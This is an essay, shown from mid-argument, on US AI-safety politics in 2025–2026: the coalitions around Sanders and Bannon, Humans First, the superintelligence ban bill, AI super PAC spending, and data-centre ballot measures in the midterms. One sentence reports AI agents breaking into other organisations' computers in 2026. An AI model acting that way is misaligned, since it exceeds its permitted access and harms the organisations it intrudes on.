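None of these attempts had produced a federal statute by December 2026, but pressure on the states had some effect without one. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law, and Colorado replaced it to end the lawsuit before any court had ruled. Votes in Congress could not prevent a state from changing its own law in this way. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

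Some Republicans kept resisting. Doug Fiefia, a state representative in Utah, proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died. Four months later Fiefia won 69.5% of the vote in a primary, unseating a Republican state senator. He was also among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against a three-year freeze, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes.

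The FRONTIER Act, as drafted, shows how this coalition could split. The bill would keep state protections for minors, so conservatives who joined in 2025 mainly to protect children could accept it, but campaigners worried about loss of control would lose the state rules on dangerous models. Fiefia told the panel Keith covered that states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

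In November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill in which federal law would set only a minimum and stricter state laws would stay in force. This was close to what opponents of pre-emption wanted, but Obernolte had not agreed to it by the end of the month.

### From stopping a measure to proposing one

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signers included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They did not say who should impose the ban or how to enforce it.

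The institute followed this in March 2026 with a broader text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the declaration's website describes as "a declaration for keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence". According to National Public Radio (NPR), its 33 principles include protecting people's agency and liberty and holding AI companies accountable for the effects of their technology. Its endorsers include the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

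Signing the declaration commits an organisation to little beyond publicly endorsing its principles, which critics can quote if the organisation acts otherwise. Pause AI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, signed it, and so did the American Federation of Teachers. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, cited an agreement with Microsoft to protect students' data as the type of solution she wanted, according to Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*. Both organisations could sign because the declaration did not require them to choose between stopping the companies and bargaining with them.

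The Pro-Human Assembly brought many of these people together in Washington on 15 September 2026. The speakers included Blackburn, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, the conservative Texas Republican congressman Chip Roy, and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot. Garcia told Curi that bereaved parents would not accept a bad AI law in return for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill they had sought for years. She set this limit before anyone had asked her to compromise, which most of the larger organisations did not do.

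### Whether Sanders and Bannon had an alliance

Sanders's spokesperson had said that he and Bannon would not share a stage, yet several reports said that they did. The accounts are compatible because the two men used the same stage at different times. Scripps News reported that they spoke back to back, and NPR reported that Bannon took the stage directly after Sanders.

It matters more whether Sanders and Bannon coordinated. The Future of Life Institute had to arrange the programme with each of them, but neither had to speak to the other. They shared an event but issued no joint statement and asked for different measures, so this was neither an alliance nor quite parallel action. For Sanders it had most of the public drawbacks of an alliance, since commentators linked his name to Bannon's, and it brought him no promise of support for his bill.

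A clearer case of alliance came the next day, 16 September, when a group of organisations wrote to the Senate's two party leaders about AI legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter, and its signers included ARI itself, the Future of Life Institute, the progressive watchdogs Common Cause and Public Citizen, and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government, independent audits of advanced models, and a federal minimum that would let states go further. They called these terms "the minimum threshold" for a federal law.

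The signers were groups that acted openly and agreed on particular demands, while remaining free to disagree about everything else. Senators could check a draft against these demands, and each group's members could tell whether their group was keeping to them. The Assembly had more famous speakers, but the letter gave Congress a much clearer idea of what left and right would support together.

### How far the agreement went

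Sanders and Bannon both thought the AI companies could not be trusted to police themselves, and both wanted more time. But their programmes differed on most other important questions.

| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Mandatory testing and government approval before release |
| Who should act | Congress, through a new federal department | The president, by executive action |
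| Other countries | A treaty with China and binding international rules | No chips, technology or knowledge for China |
| Chinese researchers | No exclusion proposed at the Assembly | Removal of all Chinese nationals from American labs |

According to Scripps News, Bannon told the audience, "This is not legislation; this has to be executive action". Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* describes a similar split between Bannon and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who sponsored Sanders's bill in the House. Casar wants laws that limit concentrated power and regulators with the money to enforce them, whereas Bannon wants a president to use executive power against the industry. The president in September 2026 was Trump, whose ignorance of AI Sanders had just called "truly embarrassing". A progressive who wanted less power in the hands of a few people would be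 unlikely to want Trump in sole charge of AI, and a nationalist could fear what a future Democratic president would do with a new federal department.

Sanders and Bannon were somewhat closer on China than their speeches suggested. The bill Sanders introduced would direct the government to use "policies such as export controls" to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and Bannon also wanted to deny China advanced chips. They could have campaigned together for limits on chip exports. But Sanders wanted the controls to support an international agreement, and China is unlikely to sign one while the United States expels its citizens and cuts off every exchange. A partner who helps pass export controls may then oppose the treaty they were meant to support.

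*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that pressure grew in Congress that November to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill, and that the leaders of both parties in the House favoured doing so.

### Objections to Humans First

Humans First has done more than any other group to organise conservatives against uncontrolled AI, and it also recruits on the left. It has a separate leader for each side, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine and climate campaigner who helped organise events for Kamala Harris, leads the work with the left. Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, leads the work with conservatives. Joe Allen, a senior fellow at the group, reported on AI for Bannon's podcast.

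Some critics on the left think its supporters do not know enough about whom they are joining. Spitfire News described an event where three organisers with backgrounds in left-wing campaigning spoke to a mostly liberal-looking audience. Allen, who voted for Trump, sat in a back corner and did not speak. People who came because they admire Sanders might have wanted to know about Allen's connection to Bannon, and Kremer's supporters might also want to know that some of their organisers come from the left. Humans First did not hide its conservative side, since Kremer and Bannon had signed a public letter in May. But White's norms require that each side's members can judge the alliance for themselves, and an audience cannot do that at an event where it meets only one side.

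Critics also object to the group's allies for supporting child-safety bills that, the critics say, would restrict information about LGBTQ people. If a law requires companies to keep harmful material from children but does not define "harmful" precisely, an official who thinks reading about being transgender harms children could use the law against such material. A gay teenager in a hostile family may struggle to find information about LGBTQ people anywhere else. These bills correspond to the harmful law in the earlier example, which the partner gains the influence to pass.

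The bills' conservative supporters point to children whom chatbots have encouraged to harm themselves, and they may think a partner who opposes the bills puts ideology ahead of those children. Defenders of the alliance can add that testing AI models before release has nothing to do with what teenagers may read, so a progressive group can support the testing and fight the bills. Sponsors can also change a bill. After Blackburn and Blumenthal narrowed the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024, several national LGBTQ organisations dropped their opposition, although civil liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union did not.

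Separating the two subjects is good advice and would usually keep a progressive partner from becoming complicit, but it is hard to do here because child safety brought many conservatives into the campaign. They will probably want it included in any larger package, and the organisers of a joint event will want bereaved parents on the programme. A progressive group that intends to oppose part of the child-safety agenda should therefore say so at the start.

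In October, Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" that combined export controls with visa restrictions, according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026). Nationalists may regard both as ways to keep dangerous technology from China. But the group's May call for testing did not include visa rules, and many of the people McCoy was recruiting would oppose them. If they stay in the group, their membership helps promote an immigration policy they did not join to support.

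### Conservatives or AI-fairness groups

People who work on catastrophic AI risk also argue on internet forums about which groups are their more natural partners. Some want to work with conservatives. Others prefer AI-fairness or AI-ethics groups, which campaign against discrimination, surveillance and other present harms from AI.

One reason to ally with conservatives is that Republicans controlled Congress and the White House in 2025, and a few of them decided the fate of the moratorium. Another is that some religious conservatives share the main worry, that people will build something they cannot control and should not make. Allen told Woolf that trying to create something greater than the human mind was among "the most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could attempt. Someone who believes that will remain concerned about AI even if companies fix problems such as biased hiring software.

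AI-fairness groups are less likely to accept this reason. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) summarises a common criticism that talk of an apocalypse is another form of hype for the industry and distracts from AI's effects on people now. Roger McNamee, an investor turned critic of Silicon Valley, told Woolf that existential risk could not come from a machine that "applies statistical processes to stored data". He thought it could only come from mass unemployment followed by revolution.

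But these critics often want similar rules. An independent auditor can check a model both for discrimination and for a tendency to escape its controls, and mandatory incident reporting helps with both problems. Many AI-fairness groups also have years of experience writing such rules. A campaigner who already agrees with them about immigration or gay rights would face fewer questions of complicity in working with them.

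The argument about partners therefore resembles the disagreement between White and Sunstein. White would look for a shared reason, which religious conservatives can sometimes offer, while Sunstein would be content with a shared rule, which AI-fairness groups can offer more often. A shared reason probably matters more for a campaign to prohibit superintelligence, because people who doubt that the danger exists will not demand such a large sacrifice. A shared rule may be enough for a law on audits.

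A campaign does not always have to choose between left and right, since progressive watchdogs and a conservative family institute signed the same letter to the Senate. But the letter did not mention discrimination. Trump had attacked state rules against AI discrimination as "Woke AI", and asking for such rules might have driven conservatives away. AI-fairness groups could reasonably ask why their main concern is the one being put off.

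### What conservatives fear from the left

Conservatives who agree with Sanders about the danger have their own reasons to hesitate. The columnist in The Blaze believes in limited government and wrote that sweeping intervention usually causes more problems than it solves. He asked whether Sanders wanted to freeze innovation, follow European regulation or build political standards into AI systems. A conservative who helps create an AI regulator may later see a progressive government use it to decide what AI systems can say about race or religion.

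Sanders has given conservatives grounds for concern. In November 2025 he said that OpenAI should be broken up, and he described technology that would benefit ordinary people instead of a handful of billionaires. To many conservatives this sounds like the socialism they have always opposed, now justified by AI.

Some also want a different pace. A group of Christian ministers who urged caution on the White House in May 2025 wrote that they wanted the AI revolution to keep "accelerating responsibly". They could support safety tests, but hardly a pause. Bannon was suspicious of safety rules because he thought the companies calling for regulation were trying to create "a moat, a cartel" that would protect them from competitors. In Yandle's terms, he was accusing bootleggers of talking like Baptists. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* had predicted in the spring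 that a broad coalition of AI sceptics would be hard to assemble.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, according to their press release, which the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives the date as 3 September, but Sanders first announced the idea that day. At the Assembly on 15 September, he said he would introduce the bill the following week.

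Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Companies that broke the ban could face forced dissolution, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The official summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' press release describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The summary's wording is considerably broader, and a court could read it to cover systems that few people would call superintelligent.

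The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar presented the bill as a top priority for Democrats if they won the November elections. This may have encouraged progressives, but it gave Republicans little reason to support the bill. The day before the bill appeared, Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence".

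If Congress does not pass the bill before a new Congress meets in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. The bill proposed much of what the signers of the October 2025 statement had called for, but most of the conservatives among them would have disliked its new department and penalties.

### What Humans First obtained

In May 2026 Kremer, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies signed the Humans First letter, asking the president to order safety tests for the most powerful AI models. Straight Arrow News' *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* quotes the letter's demand for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" before release. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute among the signers. The institute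 therefore had a representative in a conservative campaign that appealed to Trump in language his supporters use, while it was also building a broader coalition with unions and progressives.

Trump was then planning to sign an order on voluntary controls, but he cancelled the signing at the last minute on 21 May. Observers blamed his allies in Silicon Valley. In June he signed an order allowing companies to share advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI, some in MAGA world fret*.

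Humans First had asked for mandatory tests and government approval, but the order contained neither. The letter appeared days before the planned signing, so it probably did not influence the first version of the order. The group may have helped persuade Trump to sign something after he cancelled the signing, but the companies' allies evidently had more influence on the terms. Bannon's strategy was to work through Trump, who disagreed with him.

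The months after the Assembly followed a similar pattern. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills, and on the 29th Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In October, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days. The FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The demands are compulsory, but they are part of a consumer protection investigation and don't require anyone to test a model.

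The midterm elections in November gave Democrats majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Two Democrats and a Republican launched an AI safety caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members. Democrats will not need Republican votes to pass an AI bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they will need at least four Republicans there. To override a veto by Trump, they will need 67 senators and, if everyone votes, 290 representatives, so at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives would have to join them.

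## AI safety groups and data-centre opponents in the 2026 US elections

Many of the Democrats who won seats in Congress in November 2026 had campaigned against data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems. People who live near a proposed data centre mostly worry about electricity bills, noise and water. AI safety groups worry that a company will build a system nobody can control. Both have a reason to support a limit on data centres, but if the company builds somewhere else, the residents get what they want and the safety groups gain nothing.

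When Jamil Davis knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, people kept bringing up utility bills and data centres, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Opposition to data centres grew largely out of Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a site owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Black environmental activists have long wanted a say in whether such sites can be built in their neighbourhoods.

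Each side has reasons to reject the other. Much of the money for AI safety politics comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, and from its staff. *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that Anthropic is "scrambling" for small data-centre projects, so a resident who opposes a data centre may suspect that she is helping one AI company against another. Safety campaigners often like technology, and may think that these residents would block something useful over a few dollars a month.

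The two movements mostly acted in parallel in 2026. They came closest to working together in elections, where some committees supported candidates who wanted to regulate both AI and data centres.

### The committees and their money

Most of the election money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wants one federal law in place of state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

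Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee that had spent heavily in 2024 to punish a few critics and reward friends in both parties. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned advertisements on topics such as immigration and the economy, which need not mention AI.

Public First started a few months later to oppose it and to support candidates who want stricter rules. It has one super PAC for Democrats, one for Republicans, and a non-profit, Public First Action. The non-profit raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026)). Anthropic barred any use of its gift on elections (Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026)).

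Two other committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, tried to make the industry's support a liability for any candidate who accepted it. The results in the table come from Gage and from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light federal law in place of state laws | Binding rules for the leading AI developers | Making AI-industry money toxic |
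| Main donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic (to the non-profit) and Anthropic staff | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors |
| Results in 2026 | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 candidates won | All 10 targets lost |

Estimates of what each side spent differ because they count different things. Committees must report independent expenditures to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). These pay for advertising and other work for or against a candidate. Gage puts them at $27.9 million for the industry's side and $44.4 million for the safety committees and their populist allies, up to 6 November. NDTV Profit gives higher totals of at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, by Public First's own count. These totals probably also include running costs and advertising that doesn't ask for a vote.

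Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, adds that over $30 million of Leading the Future's money passed through newly formed Delaware companies. One watchdog considers this a breach of the disclosure rules. All these figures predate the committees' post-election reports, which were due on 3 December.

On either count, the safety side spent more than the industry's committees. Neither network was close to the largest source of technology money, since Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the elections, mostly for Republicans.

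### Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a state law on AI transparency. In June 2026 he lost the Democratic primary for a safe House seat in Manhattan to Micah Lasher, by about 35% to 39%. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and AI safety committees spent well over twice as much for him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*.

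The advertisements may not have decided the race. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Some observers thought the attacks had made Bores better known, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported a claim that he had been polling in single digits before they began. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores, but Lasher, who won, also supports AI regulation. He too co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centres.

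The victory also cost the group a planned second gift of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after OpenAI employees protested. Leading the Future then became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

### The November results

Leading the Future had 41 wins, but it mostly chose safe seats. It lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. In South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points, its network spent millions of dollars on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

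Public First lost more of its races but took on harder ones. Its winning candidates included Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, both Democrats who had written state AI laws. Most of its Republican candidates lost, although Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

Gage credits Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together with 11 defeats in 11 attempts, but this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so only ten candidates lost. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and many of them would probably have lost anyway. A committee that chose vulnerable Republicans for unrelated reasons could have had the same record.

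### The local ballot measures

Towns, cities and counties in ten states also voted directly on data centres. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local votes, 40 of which went in favour of limits. *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, counts 45, with 44 in favour. The exception in both counts is Harwood, North Dakota.

The numbers come from different lists. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* used a list of 45 from the website Data Centers on the Ballot. On the morning after the vote, 33 limits had passed, six were ahead, one had lost and five places had reported nothing. If all 11 undecided limits passed, the total would be 44 of 45, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that also counted 44 limits approved. The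 list of 41 cannot be an unfinished version of the same count, because the National Law Review reports that officials had counted the votes on all 41.

The shorter list probably leaves out four measures that its compilers missed or did not consider to be about data centres. The boundary is unclear, since even Harwood's measure covered large industrial projects in general. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) gives 41 measures but cites the website that Engadget used for 45. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, reports a separate Ballotpedia count for the whole year, in which 46 of 47 decided measures favoured limits. The share is about 98% in all three counts.

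Many of the measures apply only to projects above a threshold, such as 25 megawatts of electrical demand, or last only a short time, such as 180 days. The New Republic's headline that these states voted to ban data centres is therefore wrong. Some measures are much stricter, such as the outright bans that more than three-quarters of voters chose in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard.

*The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues) found that 77% of 265,967 votes favoured restrictions on data centres. This is not an estimate of national opinion, because citizens started more than half of the measures, and they are most likely to do that where opposition is already strong. National surveys also find majorities against having a data centre nearby.

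### What the 56% measured

In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That is a remarkably high share for a subject that hardly featured in earlier elections, but for several reasons it cannot be read as a vote about catastrophic risk.

- The question put AI and data centres together, so a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of extinction gave the same answer.
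- Voters could name several factors. More of them cited corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran and immigration enforcement, according to the Center for AI Safety.
- A factor can work in either direction, and someone who wanted more data centres could also call them crucial.

In the same exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI will do society more harm than good, but the harm they expect could be unemployment rather than catastrophe. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 survey in which existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. People may have become more worried about existential risk since then, particularly after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, but the exit poll cannot show how many did.

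### Whether limits on data centres reduce catastrophic risk

The Center for AI Safety doubts that data-centre limits will prevent a catastrophe. If one state blocks a project, the company can build in another, and if the whole country blocks it, companies will build abroad because of the money at stake. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) mentions that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

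Developers can also improve AI without new buildings, by finding algorithms that get more out of each computer. Suppose, using invented figures, that limits cut the computing power available for the largest training runs by a fifth, while better algorithms doubled each year what a given amount of computing power could achieve. Developers would make up the loss in log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 years, or about four months, and sooner if they were adding computers elsewhere. The center also thinks that AI systems could become dangerous before a shortage of data centres slows anyone down. It concludes that preventing a catastrophe may require rules on how companies develop AI.

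So far the limits have had little measurable effect. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, with a combined demand of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to bring another 38 gigawatts into use by 2027. The count cannot include projects that companies dropped before announcing them, so it understates the effect, but probably not by enough to change that conclusion.

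Four months could still be valuable if a government used them to pass a safety law, but delay alone only postpones the danger. The case for buying time is stronger for a national moratorium, which would at least stop companies from moving between states. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 candidates who ran on a federal moratorium and won seats in Congress. Josh Hawley, a Republican, backed one the day after the election.

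Supporters of the alliance also hope that people who come to meetings about data centres' water use will stay to hear about the risk of losing control of AI. Alex McCoy of Humans First, which recruits on both left and right, told Transformer that data centres, jobs and children's safety are the "symptoms". He thinks the underlying problem is that a set of investors and executives are gathering enormous power without answering to anyone. Residents whose council approved a data centre against their wishes already believe that AI companies ignore the public, so they may be more willing than most people to believe that the companies would also ignore a warning about safety.

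But companies can satisfy the residents without satisfying the safety groups. In the week of the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds, according to HeadTopics' *Democrats who oppose AI data centres win key midterm races across US*. If developers pay for their own electricity and build quieter cooling systems, many residents will have no reason to keep campaigning, just as the taxpayers' league in the earlier example would lose interest once the missile became cheap.

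Wisconsin's governor-elect, David Crowley, supported a moratorium during the campaign. The plans he described afterwards were about disclosing water and energy use, protecting customers from higher bills and getting consent from local communities. These are reasonable aims for a governor, but none of them makes AI models safer.

Limits can also benefit companies that already have data centres. The National Law Review tells owners that existing sites may command higher rents as new ones become harder to build, so some owners could support the limits residents want in order to profit from them, a pattern known as "bootleggers and Baptists".

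### Leicht's case for a settlement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in late 2025 that safety advocates should make a deal with the "tech right", the pro-industry officials and investors around Trump. Both sides would back a federal law that overrode state AI laws and set safety rules for the most advanced models. Many safety advocates saw the tech right as their main opponent, and David Sacks, its leading figure in the White House, had repeatedly attacked them.

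Leicht told the tech right that its position was weaker than it looked. It offered Trump expertise and business connections but few voters, so it got its way mainly on subjects the public ignored. Once people began to care about AI, Republicans would feel pressure to abandon the tech right. He also predicted that Fairshake's methods would fail when applied to AI, because few voters have strong opinions about cryptocurrency but many would have them about AI. Candidates could benefit from saying that big technology companies had targeted them.

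He told safety advocates that if public anger drove out the tech right, populists who understood the technology poorly would replace it, and that advocates would dislike them. He expected these populists to restrict exports and slow the spread of useful AI through the economy. He thought their interest in catastrophic risk was incidental and might not last once they were in government. Senators who propose strict bills they cannot pass give little evidence of what they would do with power. He added that the tech right's presence kept Republicans divided, which left outsiders some room to influence the party.

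Much of his political forecast came true. AI became a prominent issue, and the industry's spending failed in competitive races. The attacks on Bores probably made him better known and certainly cost Leading the Future a large donation.

His proposed deal did not happen. In 2026 he favoured a federal bill because he thought it would start building the institutions needed to govern AI, and that waiting for a Democratic Congress would waste time. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the elections, and that Republican leaders were sceptical too. Safety advocates could not have saved the bill by being friendlier to the tech right, because the politicians deciding on it had other concerns.

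His main warning has not yet been tested. He expected populists to take over AI policy inside the Republican Party, but in November Democrats won Congress, while Trump, who still favours the industry, remained president. The Democrats' first bills will show whether politicians who won by campaigning on electricity prices can write good rules for advanced AI.

### The case for mass support

Transformer's article on "normies", slang for ordinary people, argues that AI safety advocates have spent too long talking to each other. These advocates relied on experts with access to officials, and their opponents have far more money for that kind of politics. McCoy argues that Congress will pass some AI law, and that groups that can turn out voters will shape it. On this view, the movement has to join people who care about jobs, children or data centres, and give up some control over its message.

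John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a non-profit on AI risk, calls these subjects "side roads" to the destination. Like Bernice Johnson Reagon in 1981, he and McCoy expect the work to be uncomfortable. Sherman's career shows one of the risks. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the wording.

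In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a man who had reportedly posted in the public chat forum of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer's writer thinks that organised politics gives angry people a better outlet than violence. This is plausible, but a large movement has less control over who speaks in its name.

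Leicht has a different objection. He fears that an "omnicause", a campaign about everything, would produce a law on children's chatbots and a data-centre moratorium but nothing on existential risk. He would rather protect the movement's reputation for expertise and rely on the public's vague support for regulation. McCoy could answer that the public already ranks existential risk last among its concerns, so the movement has little to lose by joining other causes.

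The elections support part of McCoy's argument. Politicians feared public anger more than the industry's money, and the anger even changed the behaviour of people who had taken that money. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but he still came out in favour of state AI regulation. However, the anger was mostly about other things, and Crowley's plans suggest Leicht is right to fear that politicians will deal with the popular complaints first.

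### The danger of a party issue

AI became a more partisan issue during the campaign. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans on them by more than three to one. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats across the country running against the technology billionaires who funded their opponents. Greg Casar, who sponsored the House bill to ban superintelligence, won his race and promised that the new Democratic majority would act against "AI billionaires".

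Making AI a partisan issue can help Democrats win elections but still prevent a law, since they cannot get most bills through the Senate without some Republicans. After the election, Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" and called for a broad coalition. He is right about the number of votes needed, though the argument also suits his side, which opposes regulation and so only has to stop a bill.

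Public First had tried to avoid the problem by supporting candidates from both parties, but most of the Republicans it supported lost. This may discourage others from accepting its help. However, it was a very bad year for Republicans, so the losses are weak evidence about whether supporting AI safety hurt these candidates. The candidates who won will now have to find partners in a smaller and perhaps more resentful Republican Party.

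Republican voters are closer to Democrats on data centres than Republican politicians are. A majority of them oppose new data centres in their communities, according to Mother Jones. In Wisconsin, a Republican candidate's attack on Crowley, a Democrat, for being too soft on data centres led Crowley to support a moratorium. Hawley and some other Republicans could therefore gain votes by working with Democrats. Campaigns that keep local data-centre groups open to both parties would make this cooperation easier, even if some of their members would like to use the issue against Trump.

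### The charge of a hidden project

Opponents say that these alliances conceal who is behind them. Transformer reports that Andreessen has called efforts to communicate AI risks "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money". Sacks blames effective altruists, who use quantitative reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Hunt told the Los Angeles Times in February 2026 that Leading the Future did not want to hand America's technological future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers".

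Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which uses FEC filings, shows that the super PAC Public First had raised $4.91 million by 30 September. Anthropic employees gave about $3.15 million of this (64%), including $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei. Effective altruists supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety research, and the effective altruism and AI safety movements still share donors and conferences.

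The super PAC's filings show another $1 million from Public First Action, the non-profit that received Anthropic's $40 million. Under Anthropic's condition, this $1 million should have come from other donors, but the non-profit doesn't have to name them. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had earlier pointed out that the public did not know who paid for the network's election spending. If Anthropic's gift covers the non-profit's educational work, it could also free other donors' money for elections.

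Leading the Future has the same weakness. Citation Needed, a project that tracks technology companies' political spending, lists the group's non-profit affiliate Build American AI as "dark money". The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) criticises both camps and calculates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors.

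The claim that effective altruists or Anthropic direct the people who oppose data centres is a much weaker inference. Residents had obvious reasons of their own to object, such as air pollution in Memphis. An activist group, Data Center Resistance, says that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. That figure comes from one side of the dispute, and FEC records cover federal races, so they cannot show who paid for a campaign in Urbana. But the documented funding contains no evidence of a common plan. Shared donors can explain why several safety groups exist and why they agree, but they don't prove that the groups take orders or that their members are insincere.

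Funding records can't show whether the charge of censorship is fair, because the charge is about the laws the alliances want. Bores and others proposed safety tests and incident reports, which don't require anyone to control what AI systems say or what teenagers read. The charge would be fair against a bill that restricted which opinions companies' models could express.

Openness would answer the charge of concealment. Public First Action and Build American AI could both publish their large donors without waiting for a law to require it. A safety group that speaks at a meeting about a data centre could say that its main concern is loss of control over AI, that it takes money from AI company employees, and that it might accept a data centre the residents would reject. Residents could then decide whether to work with the group. They should be equally frank if they would stop campaigning once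 the data centre was moved to the next county.

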